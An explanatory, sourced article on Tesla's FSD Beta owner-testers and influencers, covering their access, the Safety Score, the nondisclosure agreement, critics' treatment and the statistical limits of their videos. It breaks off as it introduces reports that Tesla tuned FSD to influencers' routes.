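# Tesla's FSD Beta influencers and owner-testers

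## Who tested FSD Beta and filmed it, and how did they get access?

Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta was unfinished driving software that Tesla, the American electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, released on public roads in October 2020. Its first users were Tesla employees and a small number of ordinary owners. Several of the owners filmed their drives and posted them on YouTube and Twitter (now X). Tesla published no data on how the software performed, so these videos were the only way for critics and admirers to see how it drove, as Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* noted in September 2021.

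Tesla already sold Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates on highways. FSD Beta extended this to city streets. In a letter to Tesla, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, described a feature that drives to a destination the driver chooses, responds to stop signs and traffic signals, and turns at intersections (NHTSA, 2021).

Tesla classified FSD Beta as Level 2 under J3016, the commonly used standard from the engineering body SAE that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and reacts when needed. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A car running FSD Beta was therefore not autonomous in the legal sense. The driver remained liable for a crash (Fortune, 2021), and California's rules for testing autonomous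 vehicles, which begin at Level 3, did not apply.

### How Tesla let people in

The first outside testers came from the Early Access Program, a group of owners to whom Tesla sent unreleased software first. Accounts differ on how owners got into the group. Vice reported that there was no application and that only Tesla knew the criteria. Rafael Santoni, a Tesla club president with a YouTube channel called TesLatino, said that "Tesla reached out to me". But six months earlier, in a call on March 9, 2021, Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it gave interested customers an email address where they could apply. Tesla also said that the next group would include people referred by existing participants, and that it would vet newcomers through insurance telematics, the driving data from cars registered in their names. DMV staff's notes on the call appear in the California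 DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), which the department released in response to a transparency campaigner's request.

Those notes also contain the best count of early testers. Five months in, the pilot included 824 vehicles across 37 states. Of these, 753 belonged to employees and 71, less than 9%, belonged to other people. The vehicles had driven a little over 153,000 miles using the feature.

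Press accounts, however, describe the first testers as customers. Hetzner (2022), in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*, wrote that Musk first gave access to "some 1,000 customers", and Claims Journal put the initial group at 2,000. Both figures are probably about right as counts of cars, but it is probably wrong to treat all the owners as customers. Tesla told the DMV that it would expand the pool to roughly 1,600 within days, and in the same month Musk spoke of about 2,000 owners, according to International Business Times. Those owners could include employees who had Teslas. In August 2022, Musk described the group that received each new version first as "only around 1,000 cars, mostly employees". Tesla gave the DMV no breakdown of the larger pool, so it is uncertain how many non-employees joined in the March 2021 expansion.

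The door opened wider in autumn 2021. Owners could now press a button to request the beta, and Tesla then graded their driving for at least a week with a Safety Score from 0 to 100. (Not everyone had to queue. Hetzner noted that Ross Gerber, a fund manager with a large following, got in ahead of the line.) The score had five inputs, which Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* reproduced from Tesla's website:

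| Input | What Tesla measured |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warnings | Alerts per 1,000 miles |
| Hard braking | Time spent slowing at more than 0.3g, as a share of time slowing at more than 0.1g |
| Aggressive turning | Time with sideways acceleration above 0.4g, as a share of time above 0.2g |
| Unsafe following | Time less than one second behind the car ahead, as a share of time less than three seconds behind, at 50 mph or more |
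| Forced Autopilot disengagement | 1 if Autopilot shut off after three warnings to an inattentive driver, otherwise 0 |

Within 48 hours, owners were tweeting about how they gamed Tesla's Safety Score. One owner, Gary Black, wrote that he had reached 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs and not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against the red. Jalopnik noted that he might have been joking. Even if he was, the tactics would work, because each avoids hard braking and the score didn't count missed stop signs. InsideEVs reported that another owner then filmed a drive in which speeding and ignoring red lights didn't lower his score.

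Tesla has since closed some of these gaps, and it still uses the score to price its car insurance. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* lists a 2025 formula that penalizes speeding and, on newer cars, doesn't penalize braking for a yellow light that the car has detected. Under that formula, a day with no penalties scores 100, and one forced disengagement alone lowers the day's score to about 93.

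The number of users grew rapidly after Tesla introduced the Safety Score. Musk told shareholders in August 2022 that more than 100,000 owners had the software, and by the end of September the number was roughly 160,000, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla gives demo to agency probing self-driving claims* (2022). On November 24, Musk opened it to anyone in North America who had bought the option, according to Reuters' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in N. America* (2022), and Tesla dropped the Safety Score requirement. Tesla removed "beta" from the name in the spring of 2024. The March 30 release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.3.10* (2024) use the new name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and include the warning that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous".

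In June 2024, after FSD had lost its beta label, Tesla was still sending a new version first to a limited number of outside testers, most of them prominent on YouTube and other social media, according to Tesla Oracle's *Chuck Cook tests Tesla FSD v12.4.1 at his difficult unprotected left turn*.

### The people with the cameras

Omar Qazi, who posts as Whole Mars Catalog, has a background in software development and has described his account as part electric-car news channel, part bad stand-up comedy, according to WOLF Financial's *Crazy Tesla Stories* (2023). He specializes in zero-intervention drives, filmed trips in which the driver never takes over. In *Watch Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Work Wonders*, Loveday (2021) called him a huge fan and promoter of Tesla but credited him with being clear that the software sometimes needed help.

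Galileo Russell, who runs the channel HyperChange, is also enthusiastic and likes to repeat a hard test. In September 2021 he drove version 10 five times under the Seattle monorail, whose supports run down the middle of the road. He was delighted with its progress, although on one pass he had to brake and take the wheel when the car turned toward pedestrians in a crosswalk. A Michigan owner named Chris runs the channel Dirty Tesla. Johnson's *These Tesla FSD Beta Testers Are Must Follow* describes his mix of dirt roads, city streets and freeways, by day and by night. Chris is also president of the Tesla Owners Club of Michigan, according to Chartable.

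AI DRIVR works more like a product reviewer. Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta V5 is out* (2020) reported that the channel belongs to a California owner whose Model S had the license plate AIDRIVR, and that by November 2020 he was reviewing each new version. He leaves the software's failures in his videos. In October 2022 he put cardboard, boxes and a loose wheel in the car's path, and the car avoided some and ran over others (Loveday, *Watch Tesla Full Self-Driving Attempt To Avoid Various Obstacles*, 2022). In 2024 he reported lane-changing problems in a version that most of the other early testers had praised. He was still reviewing new versions in October 2025.

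Chuck Cook, an airline pilot in Jacksonville, Florida, is the best known of the methodical testers. He has repeatedly tested FSD Beta in his Model Y on the same unprotected left turn near his home, which crosses three lanes of traffic and passes through a gap in the median into three more. In July 2021 he said on camera that version 9.0 was not ready, according to Tesla North's *Watch Tesla FSD Beta v9.0 vs Unprotected Left Turns* (2021). A year later, when a New York Times reporter spent a day in the car, Cook was impressed by the progress but still said the technology "is not ready to take the driver out of the seat". The reporter's article, which Jordan News also ran as *What riding in a self-driving Tesla tells us about the future*, adds that advertising and viewers' donations pay for his cameras.

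John Bernal, of AI Addict, had the closest tie to Tesla, as an employee who helped train the beta software until he lost the job in February 2022. The next month, he said on WBUR's *First Person* (2022) that he loved the software and trusted it with his life on freeways. He also said that he might go 30 or 40 miles without intervening and then have to intervene 10 or 20 times on the same route. He said that his car had hit a plastic bollard in San Jose and that the system was not "anywhere close to safe for an average consumer".

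### What they stood to gain or lose

Tesla did not pay the testers, and at least the ordinary owners among them had paid Tesla for the FSD option, which cost as much as $10,000 by 2021. Vice found that the testers all seemed to be investors in Tesla, presidents of fan clubs or people who had otherwise publicly professed loyalty to the company, though it did not say which testers owned shares. The vast majority posted referral links, which earned them benefits such as free charging when somebody used one. Access to the beta also helped them earn advertising income, because viewers came to see software that hardly anyone else had.

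Tesla could take the software away, and owners who used the request button had to tick a box acknowledging that access "can be revoked at any time". Most of the testers who declined interviews with Vice said they feared losing access, not being sued under the nondisclosure agreement they had accepted. I don't think money explains all of this, and neither did Vice. Many testers listed their investments and their tester status first in their online profiles, and two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad.

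Tesla influencers don't always agree, though, and some criticized the company loudly in a March 2026 dispute over FSD transfers. Tesla had let owners who had paid for FSD transfer it to a new car if they ordered by March 31. In late February it changed "order" to "take delivery", which excluded many Cybertruck buyers whose trucks would arrive too late. Teslarati's *Tesla influencers argue company’s polarizing Full Self-Driving transfer decision* (2026) reports that Qazi defended Tesla's right to change its terms and mocked the "spoiled kids" who complained. Dirty Tesla called the block on transfers "crazy" and distanced himself from people who "worship a corporation". Sawyer Merritt, another prominent Tesla influencer, explained the buyers' grievance in a thread that drew over 700,000 views. But this dispute was about money, so it is poor evidence of how freely the same people would criticize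 dangerous driving by FSD.

### Were they test drivers?

Other companies tested their unfinished cars with paid, trained safety drivers. Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports, for its article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, that they kept software tests to private tracks, used trained drivers as monitors, or did both. Jake Fisher, who runs the magazine's Auto Test Center, said that Tesla's customers were "simply paying to be test engineers". Paid drivers can also be inattentive, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its driver was distracted. After her death, many companies began to monitor their drivers more strictly, but Fisher complained that Tesla mostly just asked people to pay attention.

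William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that FSD Beta should be classified as Level 3 or 4 and that Tesla therefore broke California's rules by using customers as testers. They set out the steps of this argument in a shorter JURIST commentary, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

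Widen and Koopman begin with J3016, which bases a feature's level on "production design intent", meaning what the maker is trying to build. A car meant for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 because a test driver supervises it. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and gets the car to safety after a failure, without expecting the user to step in. Tesla's own description of FSD promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman concluded that this showed Level 4 intent, and that the videos showed owners driving as if to validate a Level 4 system.

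California lets only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees test autonomous vehicles, and by the pair's reading a designee drives the manufacturer's car, not his own. On that reading, what owner-testers did was not "testing", and Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles, which requires a permit it had apparently never applied for. If Tesla denied intending to deploy autonomous vehicles, the name "Full Self-Driving" misled the people who bought it.

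Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, reached a similar conclusion. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) wrote that the system functions as driver assistance but is meant to become automated driving, and he thought that California should hold Tesla to the state's testing rules. He also noted that the edition of J3016 cited in California's regulations lacks the sentence about test drivers on which Widen and Koopman rely, though later editions include it. The omission does not defeat their argument, but it gives the DMV more leeway than they suggest.

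Tesla answered that the driver is responsible at all times and knows it. The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To “Remain Largely Unchanged”* quotes a December 2020 letter in which Tesla told the DMV that it had added 88 participants, 25 of them from outside the company. Tesla said it had phoned every outsider to explain how the car would behave and confirm that they understood their duties. On design intent, it said that the final release would still be Level 2. On the March 2021 call, Tesla engineer CJ Moore told the DMV that Musk's tweet about reaching Level 5 that year did not match engineering reality. The DMV had already found in a November 2020 demonstration that the car could not safely do all of the driving alone, and had concluded that the system was Level 2, according to a news report that techyes carries. Two years later, the DMV was still reviewing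 the question.

I find Tesla's answer convincing about what the software could do in 2020, but much less convincing about what it was for. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) observed that while Tesla's lawyers were writing these letters, Musk was telling investors that the same technology would turn Teslas into money-earning robotaxis. The phone calls did not last either. By March 2021 Tesla was preparing a video to brief the next 800 or so participants, and owners who pressed the request button that autumn saw a screen with three boxes to tick.

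Vice, in an otherwise critical article, judged the early testers "pretty decent safety drivers", generally alert, with their hands near the wheel and quick to step in. Loveday also called them very alert. Those impressions come from videos that the testers chose to post, and Vice thought they stayed alert because the software still failed so often that nobody could relax. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice that such systems become most dangerous once people start to trust them. If he is right, the vigilance of a few dozen enthusiasts in 2021 is weak evidence that the 160,000 drivers who had a smoother version a year later were as careful.

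## What did Tesla ask testers not to say, and did it remove critics?

In September 2021, the public learned that Tesla had been advising testers on how to choose which drives to post. This came out because of Galileo Russell's test under the Seattle monorail, which he had posted on September 14.

### The monorail video

The trouble came when Russell's car turned toward pedestrians on one pass. A woman in red stopped abruptly, and Russell took the wheel and apologized. The route on the car's screen ran straight ahead, as HotHardware's *This Shocking Video Of Tesla FSD Autopilot Almost Hitting A Pedestrian* pointed out, so the car had no reason to turn there.

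Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner who has a Tesla with FSD, posted those few seconds on Twitter, and the clip went viral. Russell then complained to him in a private message that he had copied the video without credit, called this illegal, and said he would contact Twitter and Ogan's employer. Twitter removed the clip. Ogan told Vice that posting it was fair use and that he had linked to the full video in the same thread.

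HotHardware blamed Tesla for the removal, saying the company was issuing requests under the DMCA, the US law that lets copyright owners demand that websites take down copies, but it gave no evidence. Jalopnik's *Two Unflattering Tesla Videos Got Taken Off Social Media Yesterday* found no conclusive evidence that Tesla was involved, and noted that Tesla would be unlikely to own the copyright in a video it hadn't shot. WhichCar reported that Russell filed the claim. His message to Ogan, which Vice saw in a screenshot, supports this, so Russell very probably got the clip removed. HotHardware said that other copies were also disappearing from YouTube and Twitter, and it is not clear who complained about those.

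The second video in Jalopnik's headline is a reason to be cautious about guessing why a video was removed. It showed a Tesla bursting into flames in a crash. The man who filmed it told Jalopnik that he took it down because the families of the people in the car asked him to, though people had speculated that someone had paid him.

Russell also deleted his own monorail video and gave Tesla's wishes as a reason. "Tesla doesn't want us sharing all of the clips," he said in his next video, because people take them out of context. He was "kind of mad at myself" for leaving the swerve in and promised to be "more selective with what I post". According to Electrek's *Tesla tells Full Self-Driving beta testers to share ‘selectively’*, Ogan claimed that Russell had also told him that he feared losing access to the beta and that Tesla fans were "mad" at him. Ogan is the only source for this. Russell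 still showed failures after deleting the video. While explaining the deletion, he had to grab the wheel because the car had mistaken a bus stop for a lane, and InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta Almost Drive Into A Bike* took its footage from a later video on his channel.

### What the agreement said

Vice reported that every member of the Early Access Program had accepted a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and it confirmed the wording with several testers. The agreement prohibited members from speaking to the media and from giving journalists test rides. It advised but did not require testers to "share on social media responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer videos. It also reminded them that "there are a lot of people that want Tesla to fail" and told them not to let those people mischaracterize their posts.

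A tester who posted a failure therefore broke none of the rules that Vice described. Some later accounts are less precise about this. The Drive's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Tester to Stop Complaining*, for example, describes an agreement that prevented testers from sharing anything negative. Electrek was more accurate in writing that the wording was not quite a ban but came fairly close. It also objected that the warning lumped fair critics together with people who want Tesla to fail. Ogan, for one, had disclosed that he owned Tesla stock.

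The ban on speaking to the media seems to have worked. Vice approached eight testers. Three declined to speak on the record, four did not reply, and one agreed to talk anonymously, provided that Vice didn't ask specifically about what FSD could do. Reporters could watch the drives like anyone else, but they could rarely question the testers.

Musk soon distanced himself from the agreement. "I don't know why there's an NDA," he said at the Code Conference on September 28, according to Carscoops (2021). "We probably don't need it." He reasoned that testers ignored it anyway and that plenty of videos were online. Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla shouldn’t have an NDA* countered that the number of videos was irrelevant, because the agreement had never forbidden videos, only asked testers to be selective.

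Two weeks later, Tesla dropped the NDA. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021) reported that owners due to receive version 10.2 had posted screenshots of Tesla's email, which did not mention an NDA, and that Musk tweeted on October 11 that the NDA would be "available in perforated rolls". Tesla was giving up little by then, because Musk planned to add about 1,000 owners a day based on their Safety Scores, and Electrek had already predicted that Tesla would lose control of the program's image once they joined.

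### NHTSA's order

On October 12, the day after Musk's tweet, NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a Special Order, a demand for information that the company had to answer under oath. The agency relies on consumers' reports to find safety defects. It therefore called any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from reporting concerns to it "unacceptable". It added that limits on what testers shared publicly also made it harder to obtain safety information. The order made four requests:

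1. Describe how testers accepted the NDA, for instance by signature or through terms of use, and whether employees did so differently from other people.
2. Provide a copy of every such agreement with testers who were not employees.
3. Provide a copy of every such agreement with employees.
4. State whether owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, and provide copies of those terms.

NHTSA defined a nondisclosure agreement broadly, as any agreement or license that "limits or discourages in any way" sharing information about FSD. That definition covered both Tesla's advice to post selectively and its ban on speaking to the media. Tesla had until November 1 to reply. A late or incomplete answer could cost it $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million, and anyone who falsified or withheld information risked up to 15 years in prison.

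Tesla's answer does not appear to be public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), from the same investigation, records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so the agency released no version of it. But the notice may concern a different response, because it refers to a request from the agency's defects investigators, whereas the Special Order came from its chief counsel. In a separate letter of October 12, NHTSA (2021) had also asked about subjects including an emergency-light update to Autopilot and the new button for requesting the beta. The public knows the NDA's wording mainly from the passages that Vice published.

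### John Bernal

John Bernal, of AI Addict, is the best-known case of a critic losing access. He joined Tesla in August 2020 as a data annotator, labeling the camera footage that Tesla uses to train its driving software. In March 2021 he posted a video of several close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which drew more than 250,000 views. Bernal told CNBC, which broke the story of his dismissal, that a manager on his Autopilot team then "tried to dissuade me from posting any negative or critical content". The manager did this in a video call and put nothing in writing, according to The Verge's *Tesla fired employee who reviewed its driver assist features on YouTube* (2022).

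Bernal kept posting videos, including one that Techdirt's *Tesla Fires Employee For Posting Critical Footage To YouTube* dates to February 4, 2022. In it, his Model 3 turned right too sharply in downtown San Jose and hit a bollard beside a bike lane. Electrek's *Tesla employee was fired after sharing video of a crash* (2022) called this the first confirmed crash on FSD Beta and said the video drew ten times the audience of most of his earlier ones. The crash was awkward for Tesla, which maintained that the beta had been involved in no accidents or injuries.

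Bernal received a separation agreement on February 11, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Fired Worker Who Posted YouTube Video of FSD Accident*. His written notice gave no reason. He says managers told him he had broken Tesla policy, that his channel was a conflict of interest, and that he had used FSD improperly. Tesla also cut off FSD Beta in his own car. Bernal shared a photo of the car's screen showing a notice that attributed the suspension to his recent driving data. But he says he had no strikes (recorded lapses of attention), and Electrek wrote that Tesla had previously removed the beta only from people with strikes.

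The timing looks bad for Tesla, and the manager's earlier warning makes it look worse. But Bernal worked on the team that built the software, and Tesla had recently made him a test operator, so he was publicly reviewing the product he tested for a living. Even Electrek, which thought the firing reflected badly on Tesla, considered it unwise to start a channel about an employer's product. Many viewers didn't know he worked for Tesla. Loveday (2022) admitted in *Tesla Employee / FSD Beta Tester Reportedly Fired, Conflict Of Interest* that the InsideEVs team hadn't known either, although Bernal had mentioned it in a comment under one video.

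Tesla had known about Bernal's YouTube channel for a long time, and its social media policy, which CNBC obtained, didn't forbid employees from criticizing its products. Bernal says he showed only what customers already had. CNBC's analysis found that more than 83% of his videos were not critical of FSD Beta, according to The Drive's *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube*.

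A conflict of interest could justify firing Bernal, but it does not explain why Tesla switched off the beta in a car he owned. Tesla may have treated his access as a staff benefit. It had offered employees the FSD package free if they helped test the software, and CNBC reported that Bernal got his that way, though he said in a video that he had paid for it. But the notice on his screen gave his driving as the reason, not his employment. His driving may have given Tesla some grounds, because less than a minute before the crash, the car ran a red light and turned right without stopping while he sat at the wheel. Tesla did not comment, and nobody outside the company can tell without its data whether his driving was the real reason. The critical footage probably contributed to both the firing and the loss of access, but the available evidence does not show how much.

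### James Locke

James Locke was a much more typical early tester. He had founded a Tesla owners' club, had spent more than $32,000 on FSD across several purchases, and was among the first to receive the beta. On August 23, 2022, he posted two videos of version 10.69 failing to make a right turn properly at an intersection with a bike lane. He wrote that there was "still lots of work to go" and suggested that Tesla fix basic control problems before working on Chuck Cook's difficult left turn.

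Musk, who had been promoting 10.69 as a big step forward, replied that people should not "ask to be included in early beta releases and then complain". Locke apologized and said he had thought Musk "wanted the honest feedback". Musk replied that Locke had contacted him directly to get into the early group, and that "publicly criticizing something he had asked for is wrong". According to Carscoops (2022), Musk added that criticism would be welcome, in public or private, once the version went to wide beta. He said the early release already had many known problems and its purpose was to find unknown ones.

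Musk's rule makes some sense, because a company gains little from public complaints about bugs it is already fixing. But the rule would have kept testers quiet while the software was at its least reliable. 10.69 was already running on public roads, and other road users could not know which bugs Tesla was fixing.

Hetzner reported that Locke apologized under pressure from other Tesla fans and was calling the software "amazing" two days later. "Honoured to be a Beta tester for this amazing product," he wrote in a tweet that Deccan Herald quoted. No one has reported that Tesla took the beta away from him.

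### Suspensions for inattention

Tesla removed the beta from other owners for not watching the road. In October 2021 it began to email drivers whose cars had recorded "improper usage". Loveday (2021) reproduced the message in *Tesla Punishing Inattentive FSD Beta Testers By Taking Beta Away*. The triggers were two or more "strikeouts", each of which disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive, or at least one strike, an audible and visual warning, for every 5 kilometers on Autopilot. Tesla told drivers that the email was their only warning. Loveday also mentioned a tester who had reportedly lost the beta and might have been taking people for rides, but he could not establish what had happened.

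In *We Did It, We Lost Access To Tesla Full Self Driving Beta!*, CleanTechnica (2022) published retired NASA scientist Arthur Frederick Hasler's account of losing access to the beta, which he shared with his wife. Tesla had warned them that five forced disengagements would end their access, and they reached the limit after 206 days. The last two came on one rural drive in Wisconsin, when his wife had a splint on her broken wrist and three small children were distracting her. Hasler had written several articles about the beta, but he blamed the disengagements, not his writing.

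The screen in the Haslers' car showed a notice that Tesla had revoked their access "for recent driving behavior". Bernal reported very similar wording, so his notice was probably a standard message. If so, its wording is weak evidence of Tesla's motive. Hasler could count five lapses, but Bernal says he had none.

### Pressure without removals

Bernal is the only tester documented to have lost access to the beta soon after posting critical footage. The general claim that Tesla removes its critics therefore rests mainly on the case of one Tesla employee.

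Several harsher critics kept their access. In September 2021, Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, posted an 18-minute video of version 10 in which she had to intervene several times a minute. Tesla sent an update less than a week later, but she reported little improvement. Cook and AI DRIVR, who also showed the software's failures, were still testing new versions in 2024. Teslarati, a site friendly to Tesla, noted that some videos showed only mistakes and were still online when the NDA ended.

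Jalopnik made the best case for Tesla. Technology companies routinely use NDAs, and most carmakers would readily silence people testing something that could injure or kill. Tesla was unusually open by industry standards, because it let its testers film, did not have videos of failures taken down from YouTube, and then dropped the NDA altogether.

But ordinary confidentiality hides a product's successes along with its failures. Under its agreement, Tesla let testers share successes and asked them to think twice about sharing anything else, which made the public picture more flattering than full confidentiality would have. Tesla didn't have to remove many people for this to work, because the fear of losing access that testers had described to Vice could be enough. Electrek wrote that plenty of testers limited what they shared because of the NDA and "fear of retaliation", though it named none.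 The Drive argued that Musk's public shaming of Locke could discourage others from reporting problems.

The evidence that testers censored themselves is stronger than the evidence that Tesla removed critics. Russell said openly that Tesla's wishes had influenced what he posted, and Locke backed down within days of a rebuke, both without first losing access to the software. It is much harder to say how common this was, because nobody can count the videos that testers decided not to post.

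### The robotaxi riders' rules

Tesla set looser terms when it invited influencers to try its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The invitations allowed riders to take photos and videos, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases details about ‘Robotaxi’ launch*. Several guests streamed their rides on the first day, June 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025).

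The invitations set one limit on posting. Tesla could suspend or end the access of anyone who shared content that showed people misusing the car or breaking the rules inside it. A later version of Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* keeps this clause. It most naturally applies to passengers who misbehave, for example by drinking or climbing into the driver's seat. A rider who filmed the car drifting into the wrong lane could post the video without breaking the rule. But the rules also forbid riders to take control with the steering wheel or pedals, so a rider who grabbed the wheel to prevent a crash and then posted the footage could lose access.

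The rules also prohibit equipment intended to "record, measure, reverse engineer, collect information about" any feature of the car. The example given is a device for obtaining secret or competitively sensitive information, so an ordinary phone video is probably allowed, but instruments for measuring how the car brakes might not be. Unlike the 2021 agreement, the rules do not prohibit speaking to journalists or contain a request to post selectively. At the launch, though, only people Tesla had invited could use the app, and they included well-known supporters of the company.

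## How much can a tester's video show about FSD's safety?

Testers who wanted to measure FSD's progress picked a hard stretch of road, drove it on each new software version and compared the results. Chuck Cook did this with a left turn in Jacksonville, and Galileo Russell with the Seattle monorail. Vice pointed out that most beta tests work this way, but without putting heavy vehicles on public roads.

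When a tester repeats a route, viewers can see whether a new version of FSD handles something that the old one couldn't. Some testers posted whole drives at normal speed, including failures that Tesla never published. David Zipper, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and a critic of Tesla's testing, told Vice that the videos were among the best evidence of cars doing unsafe things under FSD.

Steve Casner, the NASA researcher, objected to people inferring broader abilities from one success. A friend had sent him a clip of a Tesla moving over for a motorcycle riding between lanes, and began to list other things the car must now be able to do. "That's where you got to stop," Casner told him. A person who can do one difficult thing can usually do similar things, but driving software doesn't sort situations into the categories people use. A car that passes the monorail test today may fail it tomorrow,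 and passing doesn't make it a better driver elsewhere.

Version 10 delighted Russell, but Kim Paquette got poor results with it, and each could have been right about their own roads. Paquette wrote that it was "failing at tasks it was able to do previously". It no longer made room for oncoming traffic on narrow streets, and it had trouble with left turns across diagonal traffic.

A filmed failure is easier to interpret than a filmed success. One clip of a car turning toward people in a crosswalk proves that the software can make that mistake, but a clip of the car passing safely doesn't show how often it fails. Zipper said he didn't care if the car drove safely 99 percent of the time if it headed for oncoming traffic or a pedestrian in the other 1 percent. Testers reasonably replied that the software changed so fast that people might judge it by a video several months old. That is a good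 reason to check the version number, but it doesn't show how often the current version fails.

### Which drives reach the viewer

Rafael Santoni, of the TesLatino channel, said he didn't publish "90 percent or more" of the time he spent testing because it would be too much work. That reason is innocent, but a tester who wants an interesting video doesn't choose footage at random, so the published part may not give as fair a picture as a random tenth would.

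Suppose that 30 percent of drives on some route need no intervention. The chance that ten attempts all need one is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. A tester who makes ten attempts therefore gets at least one clean video with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. He can post it unedited, and it will be an accurate record of one drive on a route where the software usually needs help. Even if only 5 percent of drives were clean, ten attempts would produce a clean one about 40 percent of the time. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the car fails at the same junction every time, trying again helps less.)

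Critics select footage too, because the seconds that go viral are usually the worst ones. Watching the full video corrects for that, but it doesn't show the drives the tester never posted.

### How much a clean drive proves

Even a drive that wasn't cherry-picked may be too short to prove much. In April 2022, Omar Qazi of Whole Mars Catalog posted a 400-mile trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with no takeovers. Tesla North's *Watch Tesla’s FSD Beta 10.11.2 Drive from L.A. to San Francisco* (2022) reported that the trip took six hours with one charging stop, and that Qazi touched the steering wheel only when the car checked that he was there. He posted the raw footage and a nine-minute timelapse.

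Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* miles, its rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If interventions happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. For 400 miles, the limit is about one intervention per 133 miles, so Qazi's clean drive is compatible with software that needs an average of three interventions on a trip of that length.

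Even that limit is generous, because the rule assumes that nobody chose the drive because it went well. Another tester had made the trip in August 2021 on version 9.1. Loveday (2021) reported in *Tesla FSD Beta 9.1 Travels From LA To SF With One Intervention* that the tester took over once, in San Francisco, because something startled him, perhaps unnecessarily. That car also used Navigate on Autopilot, Tesla's older highway feature, so much of the trip probably didn't test the new city-street software.

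By 2026 owners were reporting far longer runs. David Moss, of Tacoma, Washington, passed 10,000 miles without an intervention on December 30, 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove 10,000 Miles Without Human Help* (2025). That run ended at 12,961 miles in January, when snow in rural Wisconsin forced him to take over. He started again and passed 20,000 miles in July 2026 with three co-drivers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026). A database that Qazi runs collected the mileage directly from the car. Tesla had also added an on-screen counter that resets when the driver brakes, turns the wheel or cancels navigation. These records are better evidence than a video, because no one will watch a recording of the whole run.

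Moss was also one of many owners, and he became known because his streak was so long. If FSD needed one intervention every 2,000 miles on average, about seven in every thousand drivers would still go 10,000 miles without one. Only about 1 in 22,000 would go 20,000 miles, so luck is a much poorer explanation for a streak of that length. Moss's car probably did need help less often than once every 2,000 miles on the kind of driving he did.

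He also decided when to take over. CleanTechnica (2026), a site sympathetic to Tesla, called his first 10,000 miles impressive, but its writer was certain that he himself would have lost patience and intervened at some points. A driver protecting a streak has a reason to tolerate behavior that another driver would stop. The on-screen counter, which shows confetti at milestones, now gives every owner the same reason.

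A car that needs frequent interventions might still rarely crash if left alone, because drivers often take over to avoid a wrong turn or to be polite. According to Tesla's safety page, as Electrek reported in 2026, the average US driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver has a 98.5 percent chance of covering 10,000 miles without one. Driving that far without a major collision therefore can't show whether the software drives as safely as a person or many times worse.

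Tesla has run a much larger version of the repeat-route test in Europe. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which presents the company's evidence for a European exemption, lists over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 percent. It also lists 793,000 supervised miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. The table applies the rule of three to these miles and to the owners' drives.

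| Record | What did not happen | Highest rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi's drive, 400 miles | Intervention | 1 per 133 miles |
| Moss's first 10,000 miles | Intervention | 1 per 3,333 miles |
| Moss's later 20,000 miles | Intervention | 1 per 6,667 miles |
| Tesla's European test fleet, 793,000 miles | Collision attributed to FSD | 1 per 264,000 miles |
| Needed to match Tesla's figure for US drivers: 1.98 million miles | Major collision | 1 per 660,000 miles |

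Even Tesla's European mileage is too small to show that FSD has fewer major collisions than the average American driver, and a human supervised the car throughout. FSD would need about 200 clean runs of 10,000 miles each to match that driver.

### Did Tesla tune FSD to influencers' routes?

These sums treat an influencer's car as a fair sample of how FSD drives. In July 2024, Business Insider gave reason to doubt that. It spoke to more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one anonymously, according to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*.

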